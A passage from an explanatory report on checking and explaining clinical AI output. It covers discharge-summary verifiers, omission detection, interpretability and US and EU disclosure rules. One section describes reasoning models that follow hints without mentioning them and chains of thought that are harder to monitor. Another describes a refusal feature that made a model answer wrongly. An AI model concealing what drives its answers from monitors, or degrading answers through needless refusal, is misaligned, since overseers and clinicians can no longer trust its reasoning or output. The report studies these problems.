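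Doctors' review loosens in stages, which ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes from the company's announcement:

| Stage | Patients | Review by doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two doctors approve each prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
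| 3 | Later patients | A doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or referral |

ASCO AI in Oncology gives a different schedule, with daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

The safety targets can't rule out rare harms. If the system seriously harmed 3% of patients, there would be about a 5% chance that none of the first 100 would be affected. With 500 patients, a harm rate of 0.6% would have about the same chance of going unseen. The short list of treatments probably protects patients more, because it limits the harm a wrong choice can do. But if a patient has a different skin condition that looks like acne, every treatment on the list may be wrong, and the system has to recognise that it should refer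 the patient.

These limits protect patients only while they stay in place. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health-law scholar quoted by TechTarget, warns about "scope creep", in which a company expands a tool after its approval without equally careful review. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) partly addresses this risk for the acne pilot. It forbids Nolla from offering anything outside its approved proposal, which can change only if the state and the company both agree in writing.

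### The cost of staying narrow

Every restriction leaves some patients out. TRACE missed a woman who was past her due date because its symptom list didn't include overdue pregnancy. A model that made the whole decision might have recognised the problem without a rule. A system therefore shouldn't rule out an emergency just because a message matches no rule, and a nurse still needs to read such messages.

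Someone also has to keep the rules up to date. Germany revises its procedure codes every year, and the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* reports that the renewal pilot had already removed one drug from its permitted list and clarified the process for others. Lehmann and colleagues' coding rules cover one type of brain surgery, so a hospital that wanted the same improvement for other operations would need a set of rules for each type. Writing and updating rules is easiest to justify for common tasks with a limited number of right answers, such as coding or triage.

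Nobody can list every acceptable sentence for a hospital course summary in advance, but a hospital can still standardize parts of it. Software could copy the current medications directly from the record, and the form could require an entry for "changes to blood thinners, and why". For the invented patient, the copied list would no longer include apixaban, and a blank entry would alert the doctor to the missing explanation. But the model could still write "no changes", and the form would accept it.

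## Can software check each output before a clinician sees it?

Forms and written rules leave most of a free-text summary unchecked, so developers have built software that compares the finished draft with the patient's record. In tests, the best checkers matched the consensus of a group of clinicians about as well as individual clinicians matched each other. But when errors are rare, most of a checker's alarms are false. Checkers also miss most omissions.

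### Checking a draft claim by claim

Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, describe a checker that works in five steps:

1. A language model splits every note in the patient's record into short facts, and the software stores each fact as a vector.
2. The same model splits the draft into atomic claims.
3. For each claim, the software retrieves the most relevant facts from the record, up to 50, with the date and type of the note that each came from.
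4. An LLM judge compares the claim with those facts, labels it "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed", and writes a reason.
5. The software reports what share of the draft received each label.

In one example, a draft about a patient with an infected bile duct contained 30 claims, and the judge labelled 27 of them "supported". The draft claimed that doctors had intubated the patient because of worsening septic shock, but the notes gave a procedure as the reason, so the judge labelled that claim "not supported". It labelled a claim about vomiting "not addressed" because none of the retrieved facts mentioned vomiting. "Not addressed" roughly corresponds to a hallucination, while "not supported" covers both inaccurate claims and claims that the record only partly supports.

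Chung and colleagues tested the system on 100 patients from a Boston intensive-care database. Each patient had two hospital course summaries, one written by a doctor and one by Llama 3.1 70B. Three clinicians labelled each statement, and the majority label became the reference. The work took 25 clinicians 1,618 hours, which shows why hospitals would like to automate it. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) reports 13,070 statements in the final dataset.

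For the summaries that Llama wrote, the preprint reports these levels of agreement:

| Unit of text | VeriFact and the clinicians' consensus | One clinician and another |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences | 92.7% | 84.7% |
| Atomic claims | 88.8% | 88.5% |

Open Source For You's *Open VeriFact-BHC From Stanford Sets New Standard For Verifying Clinical AI Text* reports that VeriFact reached 93.2% agreement in the published version, compared with 88.5% between clinicians. In the preprint, however, the 88.5% is for atomic claims, while VeriFact's highest score is for sentences. On atomic claims alone, VeriFact and the clinicians were level. VeriFact was also compared with a consensus, which is easier to match than one person's judgement.

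High agreement is also weak evidence that a checker finds errors well. In the example with 30 claims, a checker that labelled everything "supported" would have found no errors, yet agreed with the judge 90% of the time. The clinicians usually disagreed about errors. Among atomic claims that at least one of the three had labelled "not supported", pairs of clinicians agreed only 34% of the time. If they had split two to one on every such claim, the figure would have been 33%.

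The checker's result depends heavily on retrieval. When the software retrieved five facts per claim, it agreed with the consensus about whether an atomic claim had support 72% of the time. With 50 facts, agreement rose to 89%. Splitting the text into atomic claims can also create errors. One draft listed several tests and then several conditions that they had ruled out, and the model turned this into a claim that a heart ultrasound had shown no infection around the eyes.

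VeriFact was also poor at distinguishing its two negative labels. In one of its best set-ups, it never labelled a sentence from Llama's summaries "not addressed", so a hospital couldn't use the labels to count hallucinations and inaccuracies separately. On doctors' summaries, its agreement about whether a claim had support fell to about 79%, partly because the doctors had included things they knew that weren't in the available notes. A hospital should therefore run the check before a clinician edits the draft, or the software may flag the clinician's own additions.

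### Starting from the facts that matter

VeriFact can't find omissions, such as the missing bleed in the apixaban example. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) starts from the facts a summary should contain. A senior doctor reads the patient's original discharge summary and names three key facts, such as a return visit next week to remove a small skin cancer. Ten language models then decide by majority vote whether a new summary includes each fact.

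This jury also votes on whether the summary contradicts a key fact. It caught one summary that described a patient as starting apixaban when doctors had switched the patient to it from another blood thinner, fondaparinux. The error hid the reason for the switch, which may have been that fondaparinux had failed.

Grolleau and colleagues tested the jury on 90 key facts from 30 patients, with seven physicians judging the same summaries. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

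kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two raters agree 90% of the time and chance alone would produce 50%, kappa is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. On summaries from a system using GPT-4o, the jury's kappa with the physicians' majority was 0.81. A single physician's kappa with the majority of the other six averaged 0.67. This comparison is fairer than VeriFact's because both the jury and the single physician were compared with a majority verdict. The difference could still be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval, −0.01 to 0.29, includes zero. On summaries from a second system, using DeepSeek-R1, the jury's kappa was only 0.02 higher than the single physician's.

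A doctor has to name facts for every patient, and in this study the doctors took them from an existing discharge summary. The method is therefore better suited to testing a system or checking a sample of its output than to checking each new draft. Checking only three facts also leaves most of a summary unexamined.

Some of the facts may not have been available to the model. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) found support in the record for only 6,301 of about 33,500 facts in physicians' own discharge summaries, though the search may have missed some support. Before counting a missing key fact as an omission, a hospital should confirm that the fact appears in the notes the model was given.

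### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a batch of drafts contains 1,000 claims, of which 20 are false. A checker has 90% sensitivity (it flags 90% of false claims) and 95% specificity (it doesn't flag 95% of true claims). It catches 18 of the 20 false claims, but it also flags 49 of the 980 true ones. Only 18 of its 67 flags, or 27%, are correct.

In general, if a share p of claims is false,

share of flags that are right = sensitivity × p / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

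The same checker looks very different with a better or worse writer:

| False claims per 1,000 | Caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 5 | 4 or 5 | 50 | 8% |

As the model that writes the drafts improves, a smaller share of an unchanged checker's flags are correct. With 20 false claims, raising sensitivity to 100% would lift that share only to 29%, while raising specificity to 99% would lift it to about 65%. A developer who wants clinicians to take the flags seriously should therefore reduce false alarms first.

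Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, publish enough figures to estimate this for a real checker. In their system, GPT-5-mini scores each summary sentence for how well the source supports it, and the software flags low scores. Llama-3.3-70B wrote the summaries, and GPT-5 supplied the labels that decided which sentences were hallucinated, a term that here includes contradictions. The last column follows from the others:

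| Type of summary | Sentences hallucinated | Hallucinations caught | Sentences flagged | Flags that are right (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on consultations | 4.4% | 87.5% | 13.7% | 28% |
| Hospital courses | 6.1% | 85.7% | 13.5% | 39% |
| Radiology reports | 6.6% | 82.9% | 24.4% | 22% |
| Discharge summaries | 8.5% | 94.9% | 22.6% | 36% |

In the small check of Duke's Scout, a similar share of flags was correct (6 of 17). This error rate may be tolerable when a document has few flags. Hospital courses averaged 2.3 flagged sentences, so a clinician would check two or three and find about one real error. Discharge summaries averaged 8.1 flags, about five of them false, and a busy clinician might start to ignore the flags.

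### Why LLM judges miss omissions

Omissions remain common in newer models. In *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026), the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, included an average of 78% of the relevant facts in its answers. The usual automatic check is to ask an LLM judge whether a draft is accurate and complete, but this works poorly for checking completeness.

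In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion paper to their census of AI scribes, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) measured the problem. They couldn't use clinicians' notes as an answer key because all 98 reference notes they audited had at least one material discrepancy with the transcript, and one collection averaged 10.7 per note. They therefore listed the facts in each transcript, repaired the notes to match, and made copies, each with one planted error. The main test used 293 copies with an omission, 202 with added or altered content, and 112 clean notes.

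One measure was how often a judge scored the flawed version below the clean one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.50. Eight simple judge designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.

A hospital doesn't have a clean version of each note for comparison, so the more practical measure is how many notes a judge flags when it checks each one alone. The best judge that assigns scores flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of clean notes, a difference that could easily be chance. Some yes/no judges flagged about 40% of notes with an omission, but also about 32% of clean ones.

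Fox and colleagues tried asking the judge explicitly about completeness, changing the answer format, taking eight votes and having software rewrite the prompt. These changes mostly affected how many notes the judge flagged, without making it much better at telling complete notes from incomplete ones. They think this is because the judge can compare a false statement with the transcript, but an omission leaves no text to compare.

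The solution that helped was to turn one question about absence into many questions about presence:

1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. A second pass removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity.
3. The judge answers whether each fact is present in the note.
4. The software flags the note if any critical fact is absent, and names the fact.

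For example, one flag was for a missing allergy to clindamycin, an antibiotic. Fox and colleagues also tested a single prompt, produced by the prompt-rewriting software, that has the model list the facts and check each one before giving a score. This prompt worked well only after the researchers let the model reason at length.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged | Cost per note |
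|---|---|---|---|
| Separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 |
| One prompt with long reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 |

Most omissions still escaped. The methods did better on critical omissions, catching 39.7% and 58.9%.

Most of the improvement came from judging each fact separately. When a judge received the list of facts but still gave the whole note one score, its result against the clean twins rose from 0.57 to 0.63. Giving a separate answer for each fact raised it to 0.79. A single score can hide a serious omission, because a note that covers 37 of 38 facts still scores 97%. However, the separate-steps method was much worse at detecting false statements, so a hospital would need to run it alongside a checker like VeriFact.

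Neither method reliably found facts that were missing from their proper place but mentioned elsewhere. The separate steps caught none of 57 such cases, and the single prompt caught four. For example, a doctor who reads only the allergy section would miss an allergy mentioned only in the plan.

The thresholds also failed on real scribes' notes. Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 notes from the census, and the separate steps flagged 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission and 22.4% of those with no verified error. If 154 of every 1,000 notes had an omission, as in the census, the separate steps would flag about 80 notes with a verified omission and about 190 without one. Some of those 190 would probably contain real omissions, because the census's strict reviewers rejected many debatable ones. With a new threshold, the single prompt flagged 32.2% of the notes with a verified omission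 and 5.2% of those with no verified error.

Fox and colleagues have a commercial interest, and their method also resembles the way they built the benchmark, which could favour it. The resemblance is less of a concern because a separate fact-listing method with different prompts did about as well against the clean twins. Judges from Google's Gemini family also did much worse on omissions than on false statements. But one simple Gemini judge caught about 20% of notes with an omission while flagging under 4% of clean ones, so the choice of model matters too.

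### Using the model's uncertainty

Another approach asks how consistent a model's answers are. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues published a well-known version, semantic entropy, in *Nature*, in 2024. The software asks the same question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and calculates

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of answers, or of their total probability, in group c. Suppose a model generates ten answers about what happened to a patient's apixaban. If five are that the team continued it, three that the team stopped it and two that the team changed the dose, the entropy is about 1.03. If all ten have the same meaning, the entropy is zero. The software can flag answers with high entropy.

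The method targets errors that vary from one attempt to the next, such as an invented date, so it can't detect an error that the model makes every time. If the admission medication list leads the model to write "continued" in all ten answers, the entropy is zero even though the answer is wrong. The method also misses errors copied from the record and omissions that occur in every version, such as leaving out the bleed.

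Bedi and colleagues' system also relies partly on repetition. GPT-5-mini labels each sentence five times as supported (1 point), partly supported (0.5) or unsupported (0), and the software averages the points. All five labels matched for 63% to 90% of sentences. Bedi and colleagues caution that this agreement measures consistency rather than clinical validity.

Their main contribution is to set the threshold for flagging with conformal risk control, a method that limits how often a checker misses errors. They take a set of n documents with known errors and count k, the number in which at least one hallucinated sentence goes unflagged. They then choose the threshold that produces the fewest flags while satisfying

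(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the highest acceptable risk. With 350 documents and α = 0.15, an unflagged hallucination can remain in at most 51 of them. The extra 1 in the numerator is a safety margin that treats the next document as a possible failure. If new documents come from the same population, at most 15% of them should, on average, contain a hallucination that the system didn't flag.

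This is an average, so the risk can be higher for a particular ward or type of patient. It also depends on the accuracy of the labels. In held-out tests, between 5.7% and 12.8% of documents contained an unflagged hallucination. When two clinicians labelled a small sample themselves, the system had flagged 73 of the 83 sentences they marked as hallucinated. A version that rejected whole summaries instead of flagging sentences had to reject between 28% and 84% of them to meet the same target.

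To limit the share of omissions that go undetected, a related method highlights source sentences that seem important but absent from the summary. It highlighted 29% of the sentences in consultation transcripts. For discharge summaries, it highlighted 66% of the sentences in the source records, or about 236 per patient, which leaves a clinician so much to read that the summary is of little benefit.

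Bedi and colleagues also had three clinicians complete 75 reviews, about half of them with the flags. The flags raised the share of omissions that either the clinician or the software pointed out from 50.4% to 79.0%, and reviews took no longer. But this measure counts a flagged omission as found even if the clinician ignored it. In an automated check of the edited summaries, omissions fell by similar amounts with and without the flags. Clinicians were also about equally likely to edit a hallucinated sentence whether or not the software had flagged it. So there's no good evidence that the flags improved the final summaries.

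### Letting the software correct the draft

Some systems revise the draft before a clinician sees it. Piya and Beheshti (2026), in *AgenticSum*, describe one that first selects the source sentences that seem most relevant, then writes a draft from them. It looks for unsupported sentences in two ways. One is a prompt that asks whether the source supports the sentence. The other uses attention, the weights inside the model that control how much each earlier token influences the next:

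grounding score = attention on the source text / attention on all the text so far

The software averages this score over each sentence, and the model rewrites any sentence that scores too low or fails the test in the prompt. This repeats until the average score stabilizes, the check finds no new problems, or the system reaches a set number of rounds.

On hospital records, an LLM judge rated the severity of hallucination at 1.88 out of 5 for AgenticSum and 2.11 for a small Llama model used alone. Human raters saw a much larger difference. In a psychiatric case, for example, their average rating fell from 3.74 for the first draft to 1.91 for the revision. But the 23 raters, few of them physicians, judged only three cases, all chosen because the first draft contained hallucinations. The result suggests that the system can repair a bad draft, but doesn't show how often it would improve an ordinary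 draft or damage a good one.

The grounding score can also miss errors, because a model that writes "the team continued apixaban" may be attending closely to the wrong entry in the source. The rewriting step works only from the sentences selected at the start, so it can't restore a fact that the selection left out. Piya and Beheshti acknowledge that the system doesn't address subtle omissions.

MedAgentBrief, a summary-writing system developed by Grolleau and colleagues, is better suited to that problem. It drafts a summary from the admission note and the last progress note, then goes through the remaining progress notes in order and adds what matters from each. A final pass removes unsupported claims. With GPT-4o, the summaries included 65% of key facts, compared with 48% when a single prompt contained all the notes. Every model tested improved with this method, but it cost more to run.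 The gain probably came from reading the notes one by one, since the final pass doesn't add claims, but the study didn't test the steps separately.

*CuraView* (2026) describes a more elaborate checker for discharge summaries. The checker turns the patient's record into a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts, and compares each sentence of the summary with the graph. It then explains any problem and grades the evidence on a four-level scale. To train and test the checker, another part of the system plants seven types of error in summaries. Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. One of Fox and colleagues' judges scored 0.94 on errors the researchers had constructed and 0.83 on errors physicians had prepared for another dataset, although the judge also had no source to compare with in the second test.

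### When the writer and checker make the same mistake

A checker is most useful when its mistakes are unrelated to those of the model it checks. Suppose a model writes 20 false claims and the checker normally catches 90%, leaving two. If eight of the 20 come from a misreading that both models share, the checker catches none of those eight and 90% of the other 12, so about nine false claims reach the clinician.

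In the VeriFact preprint, the same Llama model wrote the summaries, split them into claims and judged them. The prompts differed, but any tendency to misread a particular abbreviation would have affected all three steps. Bedi and colleagues used two OpenAI models, GPT-5 to label the errors and GPT-5-mini to find them. To test the effect of shared errors, they added mistakes to GPT-5's labels that matched GPT-5-mini's. The share of discharge summaries with an unflagged hallucination rose to 27%, above the 15% limit the method was supposed to guarantee.

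Using a model from another developer should help, but a hospital can't assume that the highest-ranked model is the best checker. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026) compared models at finding errors in medical answers. Mistral Small 3, the smallest model, found the largest share of the errors, and GPT-5.4 found a far smaller share. Letting GPT-5.4 reason longer didn't raise its share, although longer reasoning did help Fox and colleagues' judges with omissions. A hospital has to test a checker on the task it will do, preferably with errors that its own clinicians have found in real drafts.

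Two different models can also make the same error if they are given the same misleading text. If the admission medication list led the writing model to an error about apixaban, it may lead the checking model to the same error, even if a different company made that model.

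## Can a clinician or hospital see why the model wrote what it wrote?

Clinicians and hospitals usually can't see what made a model write a particular statement. A clinician can often see which entry in the record the statement cites, and a hospital can ask how the developer tested the product. Asking the model for its reasons is unreliable, because in experiments models' explanations have sometimes left out things that changed their answers. Researchers can trace some causes inside a model, but not well enough to explain a whole summary.

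People use the word "transparency" for four different things. The table applies them to the false sentence about the invented patient, "The team continued apixaban throughout the stay":

| Kind of transparency | What it might show here | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A link to the source | The admission medication list, which includes apixaban | Whether a later note overrides the list |
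| An explanation by the model | "No note records a change to apixaban" | Whether this is what led the model to write the sentence |
| An account of the model's internal workings | Which concepts were active as the model wrote "continued" | How thousands of other internal signals contributed |
| Disclosure by the developer | The model version and its error rate on discharge summaries | Why this particular sentence is wrong |

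A link from a sentence to its source entry lets a clinician compare the two, but it doesn't show that the entry led the model to write the sentence. The model may have produced the sentence from patterns learned in training and then attached a plausible source. A developer can test this by deleting the entry from the prompt and running the model again. If the sentence stays the same, the model didn't need that entry to write it.

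### Do models give their real reasons?

An explanation that a model writes after its answer can't have influenced that answer. Many newer models write out their reasoning first, called a chain of thought, and this text can influence the answer because the model reads it while writing the rest. But the answer may still depend on something the text doesn't mention.

Researchers usually test this by adding a hint to a question. They pick out the cases in which the hint changed the answer and count how often the explanation mentions it:

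share of influences disclosed = explanations that mention the hint / answers that the hint changed

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model's explanation mentioned a hint that had changed its answer. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, they report that the explanation mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The questions covered general knowledge and science, and both models are now old.

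Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) used medical exam questions for part of *Walk the Talk?*. They had a language model rewrite each question with one fact, such as a symptom, changed or removed. They then compared the facts that affected the answers with those that the explanations presented as important, and found that some explanations were misleading about which facts had mattered.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi and colleagues tested three commercial models on medical questions and tampered with their written reasoning. Individual reasoning steps often had no effect on the answer. The models readily followed hints without mentioning them, but reordering the answer options made little difference.

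These tests are limited because they check whether an explanation mentions an added hint, which is easy to look for, whereas a discharge summary depends on hundreds of facts that no explanation could list in full. Leaving out a minor influence is harmless, but leaving out the main one could mislead a doctor. In the experiment where a labelled drug advert made models more likely to choose the advertised drug, an explanation that discussed only the patient's symptoms might have been medically sound and still hidden the advert's effect.

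Newer models may make the problem worse. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Both findings are about general models rather than medical products, but hospitals' tools often run on general models.

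An explanation can still help a clinician who treats it as a set of claims to check. If a model recommends restarting apixaban because "kidney function is normal and the bleeding has stopped", a doctor can look up both facts and judge whether they justify the advice. A sound argument is useful even if it isn't how the model reached its answer. However, the argument can't show that the model ignored the patient's race or an advert on a web page. Testing that requires changing the detail and seeing whether the answer changes.

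### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to find what causes a model's answers by examining its activations, the numbers each layer calculates as the model processes text. Some patterns in these numbers, called features, correspond to recognisable concepts. A feature that is active during a wrong answer may be only a side effect of the error, so researchers strengthen or weaken it and see whether the answer changes.

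Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, give a clear non-medical example. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their two-option questions, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when they added a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer. Features that detect harm were interacting with features linked to refusal, which reduced the model's attention to the correct option. Weakening a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

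A doctor who asked about a lethal dose could conceivably trigger something similar, and a wrong answer would be more dangerous than an open refusal. The experiment shows that researchers can find and confirm the cause of one narrow kind of error, but they already knew what they were looking for and had 129 examples. A hospital that finds a strange sentence in a summary has only that one example and doesn't know what to look for.

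Researchers have used similar methods on clinical text, mainly to look for bias. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sharma and colleagues (2025) found that information about a patient's gender was concentrated in the middle layers of the models they studied. Changing it there altered the patient descriptions the models wrote and some of their predictions, such as the risk of depression. Information about race was more spread out and harder to change.

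A later paper, *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025), identified a feature linked to Black patients that also responded to words such as "incarceration". Strengthening it raised the model's estimate of the risk that a patient would become belligerent. This finding is useful because the model's written explanation might never have revealed the association. But adjusting features to remove bias worked in simple settings and did little on realistic clinical tasks.

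The tools are improving. One technique, the Jacobian lens, estimates how activity in an intermediate layer tends to affect the model's later output, and uses this to list the concepts the model is representing. The original version averages over many positions in the text, including some that add mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that groups similar activations, fits a separate estimate to each group, and learns which groups to ignore. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original did. Such a tool might show whether "bleeding" was active when the model wrote about apixaban in the invented summary. If it wasn't, the model may not have used the note.

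All these methods need access to the activations, which companies that sell models over the internet don't normally provide. A hospital that runs an open model on its own hardware, as the researchers in Finland did, could use these methods, but it would also need specialist staff, whom few hospitals have.

Two leading AI laboratories have scaled back their interpretability goals. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team used to focus on fully explaining how models work, but that this has proved difficult. The team now concentrates on safety research that could be useful within about 18 months. It has had more success translating models' internal activity into text, and Anthropic uses such tools to monitor its models, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team had already moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to more practical problems,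 according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). A hospital is therefore unlikely to get a full explanation of a model's output soon.

### Why the US is dropping its model cards

Developers can disclose how they built and tested a product without understanding every step inside it. Since January 2025, a US rule called HTI-1 has required such disclosure for predictive tools that come with certified electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programmes.

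HTI-1 lists 31 "source attributes", together called a model card. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), they include the tool's developer and funder, intended patients, known risks, training data, test performance, and maintenance plans. The developer also has to manage the tool's risks.

The rule was mainly about tools such as sepsis alerts, but Mondaq's *ONC final rule on health data technology and interoperability focuses on AI* concludes that it would probably also cover language models that support decisions, if the developer of the certified software supplies them. It would probably not cover a scribe that only drafts notes, or a chatbot that a doctor opens in a separate browser window.

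The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs certification, proposed abolishing the model cards at the end of 2025 in a rule called HTI-5, and finalised the rule on 26 October 2026. ONC's summary of the proposal listed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria for removal. The final version removes only 14 (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*), but it still abolishes the model cards. Developers will also no longer have to manage the tools' risks or keep the published information up to date (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026 (GAO, *Department of Health and Human Services*).

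Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC gave three reasons: clinicians rarely opened the cards, the cost of complying discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and federal anti-discrimination rules. The government expects HTI-5 as a whole to save $1.55 billion, a total that counts savings of about $108 million a year indefinitely. The EHR Association (2026), which represents companies that sell record systems, welcomed several of the changes but did not mention the cards.

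According to Healthcare Dive (2025), the proposal also argued that there was "no publicly available evidence" that the disclosures had improved care, for example by getting rid of untested algorithms. This criticism is fair but not strong, because the requirement had been in force for less than a year and a hospital that rejected a product after reading its card would have had little reason to announce it.

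Opponents reply that the cards were never mainly for clinicians. In The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI*, Michael Craige, who runs the company Precoh, argues that purchasing and quality committees used them to compare products and audit the ones they had bought. Without a common format, each hospital has to design its own questions. Craige would have kept the cards and made them machine-readable, with a new version for each update. Nonalgorithmic reports that most public comments on the model cards opposed removing them, and that some made the same point about committees.

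The opponents have the better argument about who reads the cards. A list of training data is useful to a committee deciding whether to buy a tool, but not to a doctor on a night shift. It is less clear how much the committee learned from the cards, since a developer could fill in all 31 attributes and still report an error rate without explaining how it counted errors.

Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, and ask for it again after every update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital may have to accept whatever the supplier offers.

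### When can software avoid FDA review?

ONC's argument that the FDA should oversee the safety of algorithms has a weakness, which is that US law excludes much decision-support software from FDA review. Since 2016, software has not counted as a medical device if it meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals from devices.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
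3. It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The FDA published new guidance on these conditions on 6 January 2026. Covington, a law firm, describes it as a set of clarifications rather than a major loosening. The FDA now generally won't enforce device rules on software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Under the 2022 guidance, such software had to offer several options.

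The fourth condition concerns transparency. The FDA wants the software to present the information that matters most to the decision without overloading the reader, and to base its recommendations on well-understood sources, such as guidelines and peer-reviewed studies. The FDA also considers independent review unrealistic when a decision is urgent. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* reports that, for example, a recommendation requiring a response within 24 hours would make the software a device. Covington notes that the FDA still hasn't said exactly which decisions are "time-critical".

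Suppose a system advises a doctor at a clinic visit next week on whether the invented patient should restart apixaban. It shows the note about the bleed, the latest kidney results and the relevant guideline. The doctor can check all three and reach an independent conclusion, so the system could qualify for the exemption. A system that advised on how to stop the bleeding that night probably couldn't qualify, however good its links to the sources were.

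The condition concerns the basis for the recommendation, which a doctor can assess from the evidence without anyone having to understand the model's internal workings. That is a sensible standard, given how little anyone can explain about these models. But the condition depends on what the developer intends the software to let doctors do, and a doctor who could check the evidence may not do so.

The guidance also doesn't discuss AI directly, so it isn't clear how a chatbot that answers open-ended questions could meet the fourth condition. It might cite a guideline for one answer and nothing for the next. One of the FDA's examples is documentation software that uses a radiologist's written findings to draft a summary and suggest a diagnosis. The FDA may choose not to regulate such software if a professional reviews the output, but Covington says the status of many other documentation tools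 remains uncertain.

Together, the two US policies leave a gap. Software that shows its evidence can avoid FDA review, so nobody at the agency checks its error rate before launch. Hospitals would have learned from the model card how the developer had tested some of that software, but after 28 December no federal rule will require the developer to give them this information.

### What the EU requires

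The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires more disclosure, but most of the duties that matter to hospitals don't apply yet. The Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs approval from an outside body. Under the EU's device rules, this category includes most software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. Software that only handles paperwork may fall outside it.

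Developers of high-risk systems must design them so that users can interpret the output. They must also supply instructions that state the system's accuracy, its known risks, any planned changes and how people should oversee it. The system must keep logs. These duties overlap with the US model card, but they are part of product-safety law and apply whether or not the tool is supplied as part of a record system.

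The EU AI Act's direct high-risk requirements were originally due to apply to medical devices in August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as August 2028, and a month later it proposed removing medical devices from them. Under either timetable, the requirements don't yet bind medical devices in December 2026.

Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have also had to document the models' abilities and limits for companies that build products on them. This information goes to the company that makes the scribe or chatbot, so a hospital may still have to ask for it.

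The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that seriously affect them. The right covers listed uses, including emergency triage, but a system isn't on the list just because it is a medical device. The person can ask what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. A hospital could answer both questions without knowing why the model produced a particular word.

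### Does transparency reduce errors?

There is little direct evidence that it does. The trial of Duke's Scout, for example, didn't test the links separately from the search.

Transparency can reduce errors only if someone uses it to find and fix a fault. TRACE, the triage system in India, is the best example so far, because its staff could find the cause of a missed emergency without understanding the model's activations.

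Records of results can be more informative than explanations. Medicare is testing AI-assisted prior authorisation in six states, and Nonalgorithmic describes documents about it that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, obtained through a lawsuit. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. So clinicians approved at least 58% of the requests that the AI hadn't (22 of every 38). Some of those requests may have needed human judgement, so they weren't necessarily all errors. Even so, the figures reveal a problem that a model card written before launch could not have shown.

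For a language model, the equivalent is a log of every draft, the notes in the prompt, the model version and the clinician's edits. A reviewer could use the log to check whether the prompt for the invented summary included the note about the bleed. If the note was missing, the search failed, and engineers should fix that first. If the note was there, the model misinterpreted it or failed to use it. If the draft was correct but the final summary wasn't, a person introduced the error.

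The same log helps to assign responsibility, which is so far its more certain benefit. A court or hospital can use it to determine whether the supplier changed the model without warning, or whether the hospital used the tool on patients it was never tested on.

Transparency can also shift blame unfairly onto clinicians. When a draft has a link beside every claim, the model's supplier can argue that the clinician who signed it should have caught the mistake, even though a clinician with a few minutes per patient can't open every link.

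## Do clinicians catch the errors that remain?

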